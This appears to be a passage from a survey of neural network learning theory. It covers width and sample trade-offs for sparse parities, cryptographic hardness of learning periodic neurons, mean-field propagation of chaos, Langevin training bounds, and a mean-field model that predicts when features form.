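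Averaging the gradient over n fresh samples makes δ² about 1/n, so the effective width times the number of samples has to be about d^(k−1). For d = 100 and k = 4, that product is a million, ignoring constants. About 1,000 varied features with 1,000 samples could be enough, or 10 features with 100,000 samples. Singh and colleagues construct networks and update rules that nearly reach this trade-off, though ordinary training may not. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) had proved that either more width or more data can make sparse parities learnable, so extra neurons can help training find a function that very few neurons could represent.

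Parities are hard to learn for methods that rely on noisy correlations, but not for every algorithm. If the labels contain no errors, each sample gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown set of coordinates, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

### Small networks that may be hard for every algorithm

For some other targets, a better algorithm probably does not exist. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied

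f(x) = cos(2πγ u·x)

with standard Gaussian inputs, an unknown unit vector u and frequency γ ≥ 2√d. For d = 100 and γ = 20, its Fourier moment C_f is only about 126. Nearly all inputs have u·x between −4 and 4, where the wave has 160 periods. With ten straight pieces per period, about 1,600 ReLU neurons can approximate it to within 0.05 there.

Suppose an adversary may change each label by a small amount that shrinks only polynomially in d. Song and colleagues prove that any polynomial-time algorithm that still predicts even slightly better than a constant would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices. Cryptographers believe no such quantum algorithm exists and base encryption schemes on that belief. The result covers every polynomial-time learning method, including those that return something other than a neural network. A learner with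 exponential time needs only a number of samples nearly linear in d, so lack of data is not the obstacle.

Noise is essential to the result. If the label errors are of order e^(−d³), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a polynomial-time algorithm recovers u from d + 1 samples. It uses lattice reduction to find the number of whole periods that each cosine value leaves undetermined, and then solves a linear system.

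The cosine is not a finite ReLU network, so *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) replaces it with a ReLU network that is periodic over a wide enough range. It proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, two-layer networks of polynomial size are hard to learn with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise.

The cosine's information exponent is only 2, which does not indicate the difficulty here. For γ = 20, the cosine's correlation with z² − 1 is about 10^(−3425). The theory of the information exponent keeps φ fixed as d grows, which rules out such tiny coefficients, but here the frequency has to grow with d.

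### Polynomial width for a single direction

For targets with a fixed φ, training time can grow as a power of d. This is a problem for mean-field theory because the usual bound on the gap between a finite network and the infinitely wide one grows exponentially with time. If training takes time of order d, keeping the bound small requires a width exponential in d.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) proved in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that, for a class of single-direction targets with information exponent k ≥ 4, a network of polynomial width stays close to the mean-field model for as long as that model takes to learn the target. For a fixed accuracy, this time is of order d^((k−2)/2).

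A simplified version of the dynamics shows why the errors stay under control. Suppose a neuron's overlap with u grows according to dq/dt = q^(k−1). A small error Δ in q then grows according to

dΔ/dt = (k − 1)q^(k−2)Δ,

which means that Δ grows in proportion to q^(k−1). As q rises from 1/√d to a constant, the error grows by a factor of about d^((k−1)/2), or 1,000 for d = 100 and k = 4. A bound that assumes the fastest possible growth throughout would allow a factor of order e^d, or about 10⁴³. Most of the time passes while q is tiny, and the error then grows slowly too.

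Errors in one neuron also affect the others through the network's output, and most of the proof controls this effect. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, neurons of unit length that start in uniformly random directions, and no trainable output weights. The activation must equal φ, which must be an even polynomial with nonnegative Hermite coefficients. The theorem also requires a width of at least d^(13k), with d^(11k) samples, so for k = 4 and d = 10 the network needs at least 10⁵² neurons. Glasgow and colleagues do not think all of their conditions are necessary.

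### Langevin training on parities

Adding noise to training can reduce the number of samples needed, but the known guarantees then allow a very long running time. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues analysed mean-field Langevin dynamics on k-sparse parities, with bounded neurons and a classification loss, in *Feature learning via mean-field neural networks and anisotropic features*. About d samples are enough for a small classification error, and about d² for perfect classification with high probability; k affects the constants but not the power of d. Kernel methods need on the order of dᵏ samples.

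The convergence bound depends on a constant α from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which measures how quickly noisy particles settle into their stationary distribution. The guaranteed training time is proportional to 1/α, and the available lower bound on α contains the factor e^(−4B/λ), where λ sets the strength of the noise and regularisation and B bounds the effect of one neuron on the loss. The analysis needs λ to be of order 1/d for the network to classify parities correctly. The time bound is therefore exponential in d, and doubling d roughly squares it. Glasgow and colleagues note that this approach generally removes the exponential dependence on time from the width bound but transfers it to the running time.

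Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu found a similar trade-off for targets that depend on several unknown directions (*Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, 2024). The number of samples grows almost linearly with an effective dimension of the data, regardless of the information exponent, but the computation may grow exponentially with this dimension in the worst case. They also give conditions under which training can run in polynomial time if the weights are restricted to a curved surface such as a sphere.

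As with kernels, the input distribution can make the task easier. Nitanda et al. proved in *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning* that Langevin training on parities needs fewer samples and fewer neurons when the inputs vary most along the relevant coordinates.

### Predicting when features form

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) approximates the stationary distribution that noisy gradient descent eventually reaches in two-layer networks of finite width. In the exact distribution, each neuron depends on all the others. The model replaces these interactions with the network's average output and draws every neuron independently from a single self-consistent distribution.

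The model predicts an abrupt transition: with little data or strong noise, the neurons stay close to their random starting distribution, but beyond a critical sample size, the effect of the data outweighs the penalty on the weights and the neurons begin to align with the target. The researchers tested this on a 4-sparse parity with d = 35 and 512 ReLU neurons. The model predicted roughly when learning would begin, but after the transition the real network's error on new inputs fell much faster than predicted.

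In the real network, only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly aligned with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs grew far larger than the rest. Göring and colleagues attribute this to a feedback effect. A neuron that happens to start better aligned receives larger updates and reduces the remaining error. This leaves less error for the other neurons to reduce, so weight decay dominates their updates. The simple model produced much weaker specialisation, partly because it penalises weights on all inputs equally.

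They therefore gave each input its own adjustable penalty. If the weights on an input are large on average, its penalty falls, which lets those weights grow further. With this change, the model closely matched the measured error over a range of sample sizes and noise levels. The new model still draws all neurons independently from one distribution, so independence alone does not explain the first model's failure.

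A theorem gives the size of the effect in the limit of unlimited data, assuming the relevant inputs already have slightly larger weights. The network then learns a k-sparse parity when the noise variance is below a threshold of order 1/√k, compared with 1/√(dk) in the simple model. The ratio of the thresholds is about six for d = 35 and grows with the number of irrelevant inputs.

The adjustable penalties suit targets that depend on a few individual inputs. Parities have this form, and so did the single-direction targets in another test, because their direction u had only a few nonzero coordinates. If u mixed all the inputs equally, there would be no reason to penalize one input less than another. The researchers list targets without sparse structure, deeper networks and the course of training as open problems.
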